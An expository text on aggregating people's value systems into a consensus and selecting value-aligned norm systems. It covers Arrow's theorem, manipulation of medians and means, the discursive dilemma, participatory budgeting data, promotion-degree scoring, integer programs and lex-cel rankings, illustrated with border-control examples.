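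A shared law still requires a single decision, because a country can't check the passports of travellers who put safety first and let those who prefer free movement through unchecked. Knowing the groups can help the regulator see who would object to a passport check and why, but somebody must combine the groups' agreements into one value system or choose between them. That again requires choosing p, and also weights for the groups. If the 45 Dutch groups counted equally, a resident in a group of one would have as much influence as the entire largest group.

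## Testing whether an aggregate represents the people behind it

A consensus value system for a whole society or one group can look reasonable and still misrepresent the people it comes from. A regulator can run several checks before using it to choose norms, and most need only the data already collected.

### Adding a value can reorder the others

Suppose five residents rank three values that matter at a border, and the regulator combines their rank positions with p = 2, which gives the mean.

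| | Safety | Free movement | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three residents | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Two residents | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Mean position | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

Free movement comes first. If the regulator leaves privacy off the list, the two residents who ranked safety third rank it second. The mean position of safety becomes 1.4 and free movement stays at 1.6, so safety comes first even though nobody has changed their mind about either.

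The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings is free of such problems. His theorem covers any method that turns several people's rankings of three or more items into one. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), no method meets all five of these conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the method works for every possible set of rankings.
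- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone ranks one item above another, so does the result.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences always prevail.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of two items in the result depends only on how people order those two.

Distance-based aggregation of rank positions violates independence but meets Arrow's other four conditions. Arrow's independence condition compares two sets of rankings of the same list, so dropping a value does not test it directly. But the border example also fails a direct test. If the two residents moved privacy to last place and still preferred free movement to safety, the means would again be 1.4 for safety and 1.6 for free movement. With p = 1, safety comes first in all these cases, but that rule also meets the other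 four conditions, so it must violate independence for some other rankings.

Voting on each pair of values separately satisfies independence but can produce a cycle in which one majority ranks safety above free movement, another ranks free movement above privacy, and a third ranks privacy above safety.

Violating independence is sometimes acceptable. In *A Resolution of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, Maskin argues that the condition is too strict because it makes a voting rule ignore how strongly people prefer one option to another. In the example, the two residents who put privacy between free movement and safety may care much less about safety than about free movement, and the mean reflects this. But a gap in rank is only a rough guide to strength of preference, and it depends on which other values are on the list.

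This gives whoever draws up the list some influence over the order of the values on it. In the Dutch energy survey, the researchers kept five of 18 values, and a different selection might have reordered those that remained. Splitting security into public and personal security can also change the order. The regulator can test how much the order depends on the list by removing each value in turn and recomputing the ranking. If two important values swap places, the data do not support a firm order between them.

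### Richer data, and what they must satisfy

Arrow's theorem applies to rankings. If residents instead rate each value on a fixed scale, the consensus rating for safety depends only on their ratings of safety, so adding privacy to the list doesn't change it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one such rule, which orders options by their median grade and meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades.

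The rule works only if people mean the same thing by each grade. If one person's "important" is another's "very important", the grades contain no more usable information than rankings, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies.

The economist Amartya Sen similarly concluded that numerical measures of how much people gain from each option avoid the impossibility only if they can be compared between people.

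Of the two survey respondents from earlier, Ana rated societal security 5 and freedom of action 6, while Ben rated them 4 and 3. Both values average 4.5, so which should come first depends on how Ana's and Ben's scales compare. If one point on Ben's scale stands for a slightly larger difference in importance than one point on Ana's, security should come first, and if it stands for a smaller one, freedom should. Centring their scores does not help, because it shifts each person's scale without stretching it. A researcher could stretch the scales until everyone's ratings were equally spread out, but this would assume that everyone cares equally strongly about their values overall, which the researcher cannot confirm from the questionnaire.

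### One person's exaggeration

In a master's thesis on value aggregation, Abia Alonso (2025) compares the median (p = 1), the mean (p = 2) and the midpoint of the extremes (p = ∞) using the numbers 5, 9 and 10. Suppose these are three residents' ratings of privacy on a scale from 0 to 10, and the resident whose true rating is 5 reports 0 instead.

| Ratings | Median | Mean | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
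| Honest: 5, 9, 10 | 9 | 8 | 7.5 |
| Exaggerated: 0, 9, 10 | 9 | 6.33 | 5 |

Her exaggeration moves the midpoint to her true rating but leaves the median unchanged. In a larger society, one person's exaggeration moves the mean less. Among a thousand residents, her five-point exaggeration would shift the mean by only 0.005, but the midpoint would fall by 2.5 if her rating were still the lowest and someone else's were 10.

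The median resists false ratings because a person whose true rating is below it can change it only by claiming a rating above it, which moves the result further from what she wants. This holds if each person prefers results closer to their own rating. With an even number of people, taking the point halfway between the two middle ratings lets a person gain from a false rating. For example, if two residents' true ratings are 4 and 8, the result is 6, but the first can pull it down to 4 by claiming 0.

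The economist Hervé Moulin solved this in 1980 by adding "phantom" voters with fixed positions. He used them to describe a class of rules that nobody can manipulate. In the European survey data, the consensus preference for religiosity at p = 1 could lie anywhere from 0.48 to 0.51. Adding a phantom at 0.5 would have made it exactly 0.5, a tie between religiosity and permissiveness.

People can also exaggerate when they rank options. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one voter ranks four options A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D. The mean positions are 1.67 for A and 1.33 for B, so B wins. If the first voter moves B to last place, B's mean position rises to 2 and A wins. B would still win by median position. Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed a points system equivalent to mean positions, reportedly answered this objection by saying his scheme was for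 honest people.

The median does not remove every incentive to lie, because some people may care only about which value comes first, not how close each position is to their own. It is still the safest choice if participants know how the regulator will use their answers, but it ignores how far away minorities are. A higher p gives more influence to people with distant views, whether they hold those views or only pretend to.

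### When separate averages support what most people reject

Lera-Leri and colleagues combine people's value interpretations separately from their value preferences. Abia Alonso objects to this because how much weight a person gives a value depends on what they take it to mean. Combining the two separately can also reverse a decision.

Suppose three residents judge a passport check. Each assigns a weight to safety and to free movement, and a score from −1 to 1 for how far the check serves each value. Each resident's verdict is the sum of the scores multiplied by their weights, and it is positive if the resident supports the check.

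| | Weight of safety | Weight of free movement | Effect on safety | Effect on free movement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.30 |
| David | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.25 | −0.5 | −0.30 |
| Eva | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.20 |
| Consensus, p = 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.30 |
| Consensus, p = 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.42 | −0.5 | 0.05 |

Two of the three residents reject the check, and the average of their verdicts is negative (−0.07), yet the consensus supports it at p = 1 and p = 2. David cares about safety but thinks the check makes the border less safe, perhaps because of crowded queues. Eva thinks the check works but cares more about free movement. Separate aggregation combines David's weights with Eva's belief that the check works, although neither of them accepts that combination.

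The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call the yes-or-no version of this problem the discursive dilemma. Here, the first premise is that safety matters more than free movement, and the second is that the check improves safety. Carla and David accept the first, and Carla and Eva accept the second, so each premise has a majority. Only Carla accepts both, so a majority rejects the conclusion that the country should introduce the check. The problem first came up in research on courts, where several judges may decide a case that depends on more than one legal question.

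A regulator who follows the majority on the premises can give reasons for the decision but may overrule most people on the decision itself. Following the majority on the conclusion avoids that problem, but the regulator may then have no consistent set of reasons to publish. The method of Lera-Leri and colleagues works from the premises. A simple way to check whether its consensus verdicts agree with people's own is to calculate each person's verdict on each candidate norm and count how many have the same sign as the consensus.

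If everyone shared the same interpretations, people's verdicts would depend only on the weights, so the p = 2 consensus would always give the average of those verdicts. Abia Alonso therefore recommends shared interpretations. According to Abia Alonso and colleagues, shared interpretations make people's preferences directly comparable and leave only the preferences to estimate, but it is harder to find a list of values that everyone understands in the same way. They add that personal interpretations make the list easy to agree on but the estimation harder.

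Shared interpretations suit traffic rules, where safety mostly means a low risk of accidents. For polarised topics such as gun control, the researchers suggest that people first agree on a common definition. But people are least likely to agree on one for these topics, and a regulator who imposes a definition without agreement decides much of the dispute in doing so. In *Finding our common moral values*, a longer draft of the same paper, Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025) propose the option of leaving a value out of the consensus if people's interpretations of it differ by more than a set threshold. This avoids a meaningless average, but the consensus then ignores the values people disagree about most.

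### Judging an aggregate by its decisions

Abia Alonso and colleagues use "minimal decision divergence" for the principle that the consensus is the value system whose decisions differ least from those of people's own value systems. The regulator can compare value systems by which of two actions they favour, how they rank all the actions, or how strongly they support each one. The longer draft recommends applying the principle directly when there are few actions, and to a sample of them when there are many.

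The two 2025 papers only propose the principle, but Abia Alonso's thesis develops a version of it. If wᵢᵏ is the weight that person k gives to value i, and vᵢ(a) is the shared score for how far action a serves that value, the person's verdict on the action is

Jₖ(a) = Σᵢ wᵢᵏ · vᵢ(a)

The consensus weights are those whose verdicts J(a) minimise

( Σₖ Σₐ |Jₖ(a) − J(a)|^p )^(1/p)

In the thesis's example, three people who each care about only one value judge commuting by private car. The first values individual freedom, which car commuting serves (1). The second values the environment and the third values efficient transport, both of which it harms (−1 each). Averaging the three people's weights gives each value a weight of one third and car commuting a verdict of −0.33. Minimising the divergence between verdicts gives a different answer for each p.

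| p | Weight of freedom | Verdict on car commuting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| ∞ | 0.50 | 0 |

At p = 1, the consensus follows the majority's verdict, which requires giving freedom no weight. The weights the thesis lists for the other two values are arbitrary, because the action rates the same under both and any split between them gives the same verdict.

The same problem affects the thesis's larger test, which uses survey data from 36 European countries and covers four values and two actions, parenting by same-sex couples and divorce. Abia Alonso proves that the two methods always give the same weights at p = 2, but they seem to disagree sharply at p = ∞.

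| | Closest to people's weights | Closest to people's verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Religiosity | 0.285 | 0.257 |
| Permissiveness | 0.215 | 0.090 |
| Liberalism | 0.237 | 0.341 |
| Conservatism | 0.263 | 0.312 |

The most important value is religiosity in one column and liberalism in the other, but the resulting verdicts are almost the same, at about 0.24 and 0.22 for divorce and −0.06 and −0.07 for same-sex parenting. Verdicts on two actions are too few to determine four weights, so very different weights can fit them about equally well. The thesis claims that the solution is unique, but this holds only with enough sufficiently different actions. A regulator can use such a consensus to decide on the listed actions, but should not treat its weights as a description of what the society values or apply them to other norms.

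### Votes and values in Barcelona and Warsaw

Participatory budgeting is a practical test, because few residents usually take part but the results affect everyone. In Paris, about 6.5% of residents voted in 2023. *Value Alignment in Participatory Budgeting* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2023) looks for sets of projects that do well on both votes and values.

They used data from Barcelona's 2020–2023 process, in which about 40,000 people took part and ten districts shared €30 million, and from Warsaw's 2021 process, which had 18 districts and a city-wide budget. Each project has a cost, a number of votes and an alignment score. The score is the sum of the weights of the values the project promotes, and the weights are based on the city's spending. In Barcelona, for instance, social welfare received €403.2 million of the €2,065.6 million spent on categories related to values, so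 its weight is 0.195.

For each district, the researchers computed every affordable set of projects that no other affordable set beats on total votes or total alignment without doing worse on the other. They then applied two rules from bargaining theory. The Nash rule chooses the set with the highest product of the two totals. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule chooses the set whose votes and alignment come closest to being equal shares of their highest possible values. The table shows the results for Sants, a district of Barcelona.

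| Projects in Sants | Share of highest possible votes | Share of highest possible alignment |
|---|---|---|
| actually funded | 60.4% | 24% |
| most votes | 100% | 86.6% |
| Nash rule | 98.2% | 90.5% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky rule | 90.1% | 95.2% |
| most alignment | 85.9% | 100% |

Across Barcelona's districts, the Nash rule achieved an average of 98.3% of the possible votes and 96.6% of the possible alignment. In Warsaw, the figures were 97.3% and 96.5%.

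Most of the improvement in Sants comes from spending the budget differently, not from considering values. The city funded projects in order of votes until the money ran out, so four popular projects used up most of the budget. Choosing the affordable set of projects with the most total votes raises alignment from 24% to 86.6%. The Nash rule then swaps one project for another and adds about four percentage points.

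Abia Alonso and colleagues cite this study as showing high satisfaction among both participants and non-participants, but it measured neither group's satisfaction. It counted participants' votes. It didn't ask non-participants anything and instead used the city government's values in place of theirs, on the grounds that residents had elected the government.

Spending is also a weak measure of what a government values. Healthcare has a weight of only 0.012, presumably because the regional government pays for most of it. The alignment score doesn't account for project size, so LED screens costing €70,000 count as much towards sport as a €1.6 million renovation of a sports ground. A better test would be to ask a random sample of non-voters to compare the sets of projects without telling them which rule chose each one.

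### Deliberation

Residents could instead discuss their values and agree on a value system themselves, as citizens' assemblies do with policies. Abia Alonso and colleagues compare this with aggregation. Deliberation does not require estimating value systems beforehand, and participants can compromise voluntarily. But it takes time, only a few people can take part, and the result depends on who they are. Groups may also suppress dissent or drift towards more extreme positions.

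The comparison somewhat overstates the strengths of aggregation. Aggregating rank positions violates independence, and at p = ∞ the same inputs can give different results. Abia Alonso and colleagues nevertheless credit aggregation with satisfying formal social choice properties and always giving the same result for the same inputs.

Deliberation can also make aggregation work better. Suppose residents come to see the border question as a choice along one line, from fully open to strictly controlled. Each has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it. With an odd number of residents, majority votes on pairs of options then never produce a cycle, and the median resident's favourite wins. This avoids Arrow's result because the method no longer has to handle every possible set of rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2013 study by List and colleagues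 finding that deliberation sometimes moves people's preferences towards this pattern.

Discussion might also resolve the passport case. David could explain why he thinks the check makes the border less safe, and Carla and Eva could ask for evidence. If they agreed on what the check does, they would disagree only about how much safety matters, and their views on that are much easier to aggregate.

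Some processes already use both approaches. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a cultural funding process in Winterthur, Switzerland, in which participants cast point votes and small groups assessed proposals against criteria they had defined together. An algorithm converted the votes and assessments into virtual money for funding projects. A border authority could similarly ask a small panel to agree on a list of values and define each one, then survey the wider population about their importance. If the consensus supports a norm that most respondents' own value systems reject, the authority could return to the panel.

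## Scoring norms and selecting them with numerical value weights

With a consensus value system, a regulator can compare norm systems. The simplest way is to score each norm on how far it serves each value, multiply these scores by the weights of the values, and add up the results for all the norms in a system. A computer then searches for the sound norm system with the highest total.

Serramia and colleagues published a full version of this method in 2018. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2023) simplified the weights and added a way to derive the other numbers from moral judgements about actions.

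### Promotion degrees

A promotion degree is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how far a norm promotes or demotes a value. A degree of 1 means the norm fully promotes the value, −1 means it fully demotes it, and 0 means it has no effect. For example, a norm of wearing dark clothes at funerals promotes respect, so its degree for respect is positive. In the 2018 method, the decision maker states these numbers directly.

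The 2023 method starts instead from the action that the norm regulates. For each value, the decision maker judges how good it is to perform the action (α⁺) and how good it is not to perform it (α⁻), both on a scale from −1 to 1. The two numbers cannot both be positive or both be negative, because a value cannot favour doing something and also favour not doing it. The promotion degree then depends on the type of norm:

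- an obligation has the degree (α⁺ − α⁻) / 2;
- a permission has the degree λ(α⁺ − α⁻) / 2, where the decision maker chooses λ between 0 and 1;
- a prohibition has the degree −(α⁺ − α⁻) / 2.

In Serramia and colleagues' example, agents walking to a destination find garbage in their way. The two values are civility and timeliness, and λ is 1.

| Norm | Civility: α⁺, α⁻ | Timeliness: α⁺, α⁻ | Degree for civility | Degree for timeliness |
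|---|---|---|---|---|
| permits kicking the garbage aside | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | −1 | 1 |
| obliges agents to clean up garbage in their way | 0.8, 0 | −0.5, 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| obliges agents to clean up all the garbage they see | 1, 0 | −1, 1 | 0.5 | −1 |

Leaving the garbage is neutral for civility because the garbage does not belong to the agent. The obligation to clean up garbage in one's way therefore has a degree of (0.8 − 0) / 2 = 0.4 for civility.

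This formula handles good but optional acts badly. Giving to charity is praiseworthy (α⁺ = 1), but not giving is no offence (α⁻ = 0). With λ = 0.5, an obligation to give has a degree of 0.5 and a permission 0.25, so the formula ranks forcing people to give above allowing them to. Serramia Amoros therefore proposes a second function, which multiplies the degree of such an obligation by −α⁻, a measure of how bad it is to skip the act. The obligation to give then has a degree of 0, and the permission stays at 0.25. Since people are already allowed to give, he treats the permission as a recommendation.

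The choice between the two functions can determine which norms the regulator should adopt. With the second function, both obligations to clean up have a degree of 0 for civility and still harm timeliness, so the regulator should adopt neither.

Neither function can represent the harm that a rule itself does to freedom. If a value is neutral towards both doing and not doing something, every norm about that action has a degree of 0 for that value. For example, freedom is neutral towards wearing a hat or not, because a person is equally free either way, but a ban on hats restricts freedom. Similarly, an obligation to show a passport at the border limits free movement more than the act of showing it does. In such cases, the regulator should state the degree directly, as in the 2018 method, or estimate it by simulating the society with and without the norm.

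### From a ranking to weights

The method needs numerical value weights, but the regulator may have only a ranking. The 2023 method gives the lowest-ranked value a weight of 1. Each higher rank's weight is 1 plus the sum of the weights of all lower ranks, so the weights double with each rank (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). Tied values have the same weight.

The 2018 method uses random numbers. The weight of a value v is

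u(v) = ε + Σ u(values directly below v)

where ε is a random number above 0 and at most 1, drawn separately for each value. The randomness makes it unlikely that two sets of values will have exactly the same total. It also lets the method accept an incomplete ranking, because chance decides which of two unranked values has the higher weight. If two values are tied, a coin toss puts one above the other. Serramia and colleagues later required a complete ranking to avoid such arbitrary choices.

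The two methods can give very different weights. For ten strictly ranked values, the 2018 method would give weights from 1 to 10 if every ε were 1, while the 2023 method gives weights from 1 to 512. The ranking itself gives no reason to prefer either set.

The score of a norm is the sum of its promotion degrees, each multiplied by the weight of the corresponding value, and the score of a norm system is the sum of its norms' scores. In the garbage example, if civility ranks above timeliness, their weights are 2 and 1 respectively. The permission to kick garbage aside then scores −2 + 1 = −1, the obligation to clean up garbage in one's way scores 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and the obligation to clean up everything scores 1 − 1 = 0. A sound norm system can contain only one of the three, so the obligation to clean up garbage in one's way is selected. If timeliness ranks first, the permission to kick garbage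 aside is selected, with a score of 1.

However, the same ranking can lead to three different results:

| Weight of civility relative to timeliness | Best choice |
|---|---|
| between 1 and 1.25 | no norm |
| between 1.25 and 5 | clean up garbage in one's way |
| above 5 | clean up all garbage |

All these weights rank civility first. The formula gives 2, which selects the middle row, but a regulator who had asked people how much more civility matters might have selected a different row.

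### Adoption and divorce in three countries

Serramia and colleagues illustrate the 2023 method with 2017 EVS data for Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic. The four candidate norms permit or prohibit adoption by homosexual couples, and permit or prohibit divorce when it is justified. The values are again religiosity and permissiveness, weighted by the shares of religious and non-religious respondents, respectively.

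The average opinion of religious respondents determines α⁺ for religiosity, and that of the other respondents determines α⁺ for permissiveness. For adoption, the researchers used opinions on whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples, and for divorce, opinions on whether it can be justified. They assumed that α⁻ is always −α⁺ and set λ to 1, so the promotion degree of a permission is α⁺.

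| | Sweden | Albania | Czech Republic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of religiosity | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| Weight of permissiveness | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Permitting adoption: degree for religiosity | 0.44 | −0.64 | −0.09 |
| Permitting adoption: degree for permissiveness | 0.61 | −0.58 | 0.12 |
| Permitting adoption: score | 0.56 | −0.62 | 0.07 |
| Permitting divorce: degree for religiosity | 0.56 | −0.33 | 0.01 |
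| Permitting divorce: degree for permissiveness | 0.76 | −0.18 | 0.32 |
| Permitting divorce: score | 0.70 | −0.29 | 0.25 |

A prohibition has the opposite score to the permission, so the method selects both permissions for Sweden and the Czech Republic and both prohibitions for Albania. Serramia and colleagues conclude that ranking values is not enough without value interpretations. Swedes and Czechs rank the two values in the same order but differ on what religiosity implies, and religious Swedes accept both practices more than non-religious Albanians do.

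But the regulator would get practically the same scores without the values, by ignoring religion and averaging everyone's answers about divorce. The weights are the sizes of two groups of respondents, and the degrees are the average opinions of the same groups, so the weighted sum is just the average opinion of all respondents. A real test of the method would need weights and degrees that do not combine into such an average.

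The scoring also turns disapproval into prohibition too readily. Because the permission and the prohibition have opposite scores, even the slightest average disapproval leads to a ban, yet people can think divorce is rarely justified without wanting to outlaw it.

### The integer program

To find the best norm system, Serramia and colleagues use an integer program, which is a formula to maximise by choosing whole numbers that satisfy a list of constraints. Each norm nᵢ has a variable xᵢ, which is 1 if the regulator selects the norm and 0 if not. If sᵢ is the norm's score, the basic program maximises Σ xᵢsᵢ. The 2018 version has these constraints:

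- xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 for each pair of exclusive norms;
- xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 for each pair of substitutable norms, including pairs connected through a chain of substitutes;
- xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 for each norm and any more general version of it;
- Σ xⱼ ≤ m − 1 over the m immediate special cases of a norm, so that the regulator cannot select all of them;
- Σ cᵢxᵢ ≤ b, where cᵢ is the cost of norm i and b is the budget.

The first four constraints make the norm system sound. Taken literally, the fourth would rule out any norm that is the only special case of another, so Serramia Amoros later limited it to norms with at least two special cases. The seven-norm border example needs ten soundness constraints. Six prevent free crossing from being combined with another norm, one covers the ID and passport checks, and three cover the customs forms.

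A wrongly declared conflict between norms can change which ones are selected. In a version of the garbage example in Serramia Amoros's thesis, the candidates include a permission to take garbage to a bin, a permission to throw it aside when nobody is near, and a prohibition on throwing it aside. When civility ranks first, the best sound system combines the prohibition with the permission to use the bin and scores 0.85. The two permissions together would score 0.90, but the thesis treats them as incompatible because nobody can both take a piece of garbage to a bin and throw it aside. The permissions are actually compatible, since a person can have both and use only one.

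The regulator may also care about things other than values. The 2018 program therefore combines three criteria:

(w_r / R_max) Σ xᵢrᵢ + w_c (y − (1/b) Σ xᵢcᵢ) + (w_v / V_max) Σ xᵢsᵢ

The first term is representation, where rᵢ is the number of candidate norms that a norm represents. At the border, the customs form for everyone could count as 3 because it represents itself and the forms for foreigners and for locals. R_max is the total of rᵢ over all the norms that have no more general version. The second term is cost as a share of the budget, and the third is the value score divided by V_max, the total score of all the candidates. The regulator chooses the weights w_r, w_c and w_v, which add up to 1.

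The variable y is 1 if the regulator selects at least one norm and 0 otherwise. Without y, a regulator who selected no norms would get the full w_c for spending nothing.

### When norms demote values

Dividing by V_max causes a problem when many norms demote important values. This happens in the 2018 paper's border example, which has five candidate norms: free crossing, a passport check, a form for everyone, a form for locals and a form for visitors. Free movement ranks above safety. Free crossing fully promotes free movement and fully demotes safety, and the other four norms do the reverse.

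The weight of safety is ε₂ and the weight of free movement is ε₁ + ε₂. Free crossing therefore scores (ε₁ + ε₂) − ε₂ = ε₁, and each of the other norms scores −ε₁. The best norm system is free crossing alone, with a score of ε₁.

Serramia and colleagues instead report two best systems, which combine free crossing with either the form for locals or the form for visitors. Both score ε₁ − ε₁ = 0. They would be best only if the calculation left out demotion, as the example's diagram does.

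The three-part formula gives yet another answer. V_max is ε₁ − 4ε₁ = −3ε₁, and dividing by this negative number reverses the order of the norm systems. If values are the only criterion, the best systems then combine the passport check with either the form for locals or the form for visitors, even though free movement ranks first.

| Calculation | Best norm systems |
|---|---|
| with demotion | free crossing alone |
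| without demotion | free crossing and a form for locals or visitors |
| with demotion, divided by V_max | passport check and a form for locals or visitors |

Dividing by the sum of the absolute scores would solve this, because that sum is never negative. The errors do not affect the paper's measurements of solving time, in which every link between a norm and a value had a promotion degree of 1.

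### How hard the search is

Finding the best norm system is NP-hard, even if every norm has the same score. Serramia Amoros proves this by reduction from the maximum independent set problem (finding the largest set of points in a network with no two connected), the same reduction Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues used for norms without values. With equal positive scores, the best norm system is the largest sound one, so considering values does not make the search easier in general.

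NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and standard software often solves large problems anyway. In 2018, Serramia and colleagues used the commercial solver CPLEX on randomly generated problems. They chose problems in which no norm is more general than another, the type that had taken longest to solve in earlier tests. The table gives median solving times.

| Links between norms and values | 500 norms | 1,000 norms | 5,000 norms |
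|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.67 s | 6.28 s | 199 s |
| random | 1.67 s | 6.82 s | 227 s |
| 20% of norms serve the most preferred values, 80% the least preferred | 1.67 s | 6.37 s | 191 s |

Values therefore add little to the solving time, and can reduce it if they clearly separate good norms from bad ones. The relations between norms affect it more. Selecting a norm that is more general than many others rules them all out at once, which shortens the search. Exclusive pairs are more scattered, so each selection rules out fewer norms.

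Serramia Amoros later tested much harder problems. CPLEX solved problems of medium difficulty with 5,000 norms in under a minute. But when a quarter of all pairs of norms were related and half of those relations were incompatibilities, problems with more than 3,000 norms exceeded the one-hour time limit.

For a real regulator, preparing the data would probably take longer than solving the problem. By November 2017, citizens had proposed 1,411 articles of law on the French website Parlement et Citoyens. CPLEX could probably handle that many proposals, but somebody would have to decide which of the 994,755 pairs conflict or overlap. The 2018 paper leaves finding these relations automatically to future work.

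### Three safety norms against an open border

In the seven-norm border example, suppose free movement ranks first with a weight of 2, and safety has a weight of 1. Each norm has a promotion degree of 1 for the value it serves, and the calculation leaves out demotion. Free crossing, n1, scores 2. A controlled border with an ID check, a security check and a customs form for everyone, {n2, n4, n5}, scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The method therefore selects the controlled border, even though the society values free movement more than safety.

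All six complete controlled systems score 3, so the method does not determine whether everyone must fill in the form or only foreigners. Adding representation as a criterion would favour requiring it of everyone.

Serramia Amoros calls this kind of result a preference for many mediocre norms over a few excellent ones. In *Value-aligned AI*, Serramia and colleagues define mediocre norms as those that neither promote nor demote the most preferred values but have small positive scores because they serve other values. Enough mediocre norms together outscore a norm that serves the top value. Serramia and colleagues regard this as an inherent flaw of adding up scores.

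The weights in the 2023 method only partly protect the top value. Each weight is larger than all the lower ones combined, so a norm that fully serves the top value always outscores a single norm that fully serves all the others, but it can still be outscored by several norms combined.

The 2018 method uses random weights, so the same ranking can lead to an open border in one run and a closed border in another. The method selects free crossing only if the weight of free movement is more than three times that of safety, which requires ε₁ to be more than twice ε₂. If ε₁ and ε₂ are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, this happens a quarter of the time.

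The result also depends on leaving out demotion. If free crossing fully demotes safety and each safety norm fully demotes free movement, free crossing scores 2 − 1 = 1 and the three safety norms together score 3 × (1 − 2) = −3. Even slight demotion can reverse the result. If free crossing does not demote safety but each safety norm has a degree of −d for free movement, free crossing scores 2 and the safety norms together score 3 − 6d, so the safety norms win only if d is less than 1/6. A regulator who gets a surprising result should first check whether the promotion degrees include the harm that each norm does.

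If the harm is already included, the main reply to Serramia and colleagues is that adding up the weights is correct as long as they are meant as exchange rates. Weights of 2 for free movement and 1 for safety mean that serving free movement once is worth as much as serving safety twice, so serving safety three times is worth more. Someone who still prefers the open border does not accept that rate and should give free movement a weight above 3.

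This reply justifies the addition, but not weights derived from a ranking. Nobody in the border example said that free movement matters exactly twice as much as safety. That ratio comes from a formula, which would give the same weights whether a society barely preferred free movement or would sacrifice almost any amount of safety for it. *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* similarly objects that norm selection uses a quantitative method although the decision maker's information is qualitative.

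Even with the right exchange rate, adding up promotion degrees can overstate how much a set of norms promotes a value. A security check may prevent fewer incidents if officials have already checked everyone's documents. If the second safety norm contributes only half as much as the first, and the third only a quarter as much, the controlled border scores 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 and loses to free crossing. The 2018 and 2023 methods cannot express such diminishing returns, because they treat two norms either as redundant, and never select both, or as fully independent.

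For the same reason, the score can depend on how the regulator writes the list. If the regulator splits the security check into two norms, one for bags and one for body scans, each with a degree of 1, the controlled border scores 4 instead of 3, although travellers face the same checks. To prevent this, the regulator has to divide the original degree between the two new norms.

Serramia Amoros prefers to avoid weights. He uses a method called lex-cel to turn the ranking of values into a ranking of norms, then compares norm systems with anti-lex-cel, under which no number of mediocre norms can outweigh an excellent one. A regulator who wants to keep weights can ask people about specific trade-offs, such as how many of the three safety checks they would give up for an open border. This works only if people are consistent about how much of one value they would give up for another.

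## Selecting norms with a strict ranking of values

When weighted scores are added up, three safety norms can outweigh an open border even in a country that puts free movement first. Serramia and colleagues designed their 2020 method to prevent this. The regulator ranks the values and judges whether each norm promotes each value, yes or no, but supplies no weights or promotion degrees. The method ranks norm systems lexicographically, as in alphabetical order. A difference in the first position settles the comparison, and later positions matter only if the earlier ones are equal.

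The method turns the ranking of values into a ranking of groups of norms, then into a ranking of single norms, and finally into a ranking of norm systems.

### From ranked values to ranked norms

The first step replaces each value with the group of norms that promote it. In the border example, which has seven norms, ranking free movement above safety places {n1} above {n2, n3, n4, n5, n6, n7}.

The next step uses lex-cel, short for lexicographic excellence, which Bernardi, Lucchetti and Moretti published in 2019. Lex-cel uses a ranking of groups to rank their members. It counts how many groups each member belongs to at each rank, and compares these counts starting from the top rank.

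Lex-cel expects a ranking of all possible groups, but the values rank only two of the 128 sets of norms. Serramia and colleagues put the other 126 together in last place. Each norm belongs to 64 of the 128 sets, one of which is a ranked group, so the counts are:

| Norm | Groups at rank 1 | Groups at rank 2 | Groups in last place |
|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | 1 | 0 | 63 |
| each of n2 to n7 | 0 | 1 | 63 |

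Free crossing, n1, therefore ranks first, and the six safety norms tie behind it. The unranked sets, which share last place, can never affect the result, because two norms with equal counts at every higher rank also belong to the same number of unranked sets.

Bernardi and colleagues proved that lex-cel is the only method that satisfies four axioms:

- Neutrality: if two members swap places in all the groups, they also swap places in the result.
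- Coalitional anonymity: the order of two members depends only on the ranks of the groups that contain one of them without the other, not on who else is in those groups.
- Monotonicity: if two members tie and a group containing only one of them moves up, that member comes out ahead.
- Independence of the worst set: once one member is ahead of another, rearranging the groups in last place cannot change this.

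For norms, coalitional anonymity means that the passport check gets no less credit for promoting safety because five other norms promote it too.

Other researchers have since derived lex-cel from different axioms. *Desirability and social rankings* (2024) keeps coalitional anonymity and independence of the worst set but replaces the other two, and *Consistencies in Social Ranking* (2026) relies partly on consistency conditions. *Aggregating Rankings of Coalitions to Rank Individuals* (2026) notes that lex-cel never produces a cycle, whereas a rival rule based on majorities can.

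### From ranked norms to ranked norm systems

For the last step, Serramia and colleagues introduce anti-lex-cel, which works in the opposite direction. Norms that tie form a class. Anti-lex-cel counts how many norms from each class a norm system contains, then compares norm systems by these counts, starting with the top class.

| Norm system | Norms from the top class | Norms from the lower class |
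|---|---|---|
| {n1, n2, n4} | 1 | 2 |
| {n1} | 1 | 0 |
| {n2, n4, n5} | 0 | 3 |
| {n3, n4, n5} | 0 | 3 |

The table lists the systems from best to worst, with the last two tied. The system {n1, n2, n4} is not sound because n1 excludes n2 and n4. Of the sound systems, {n1} is the best.

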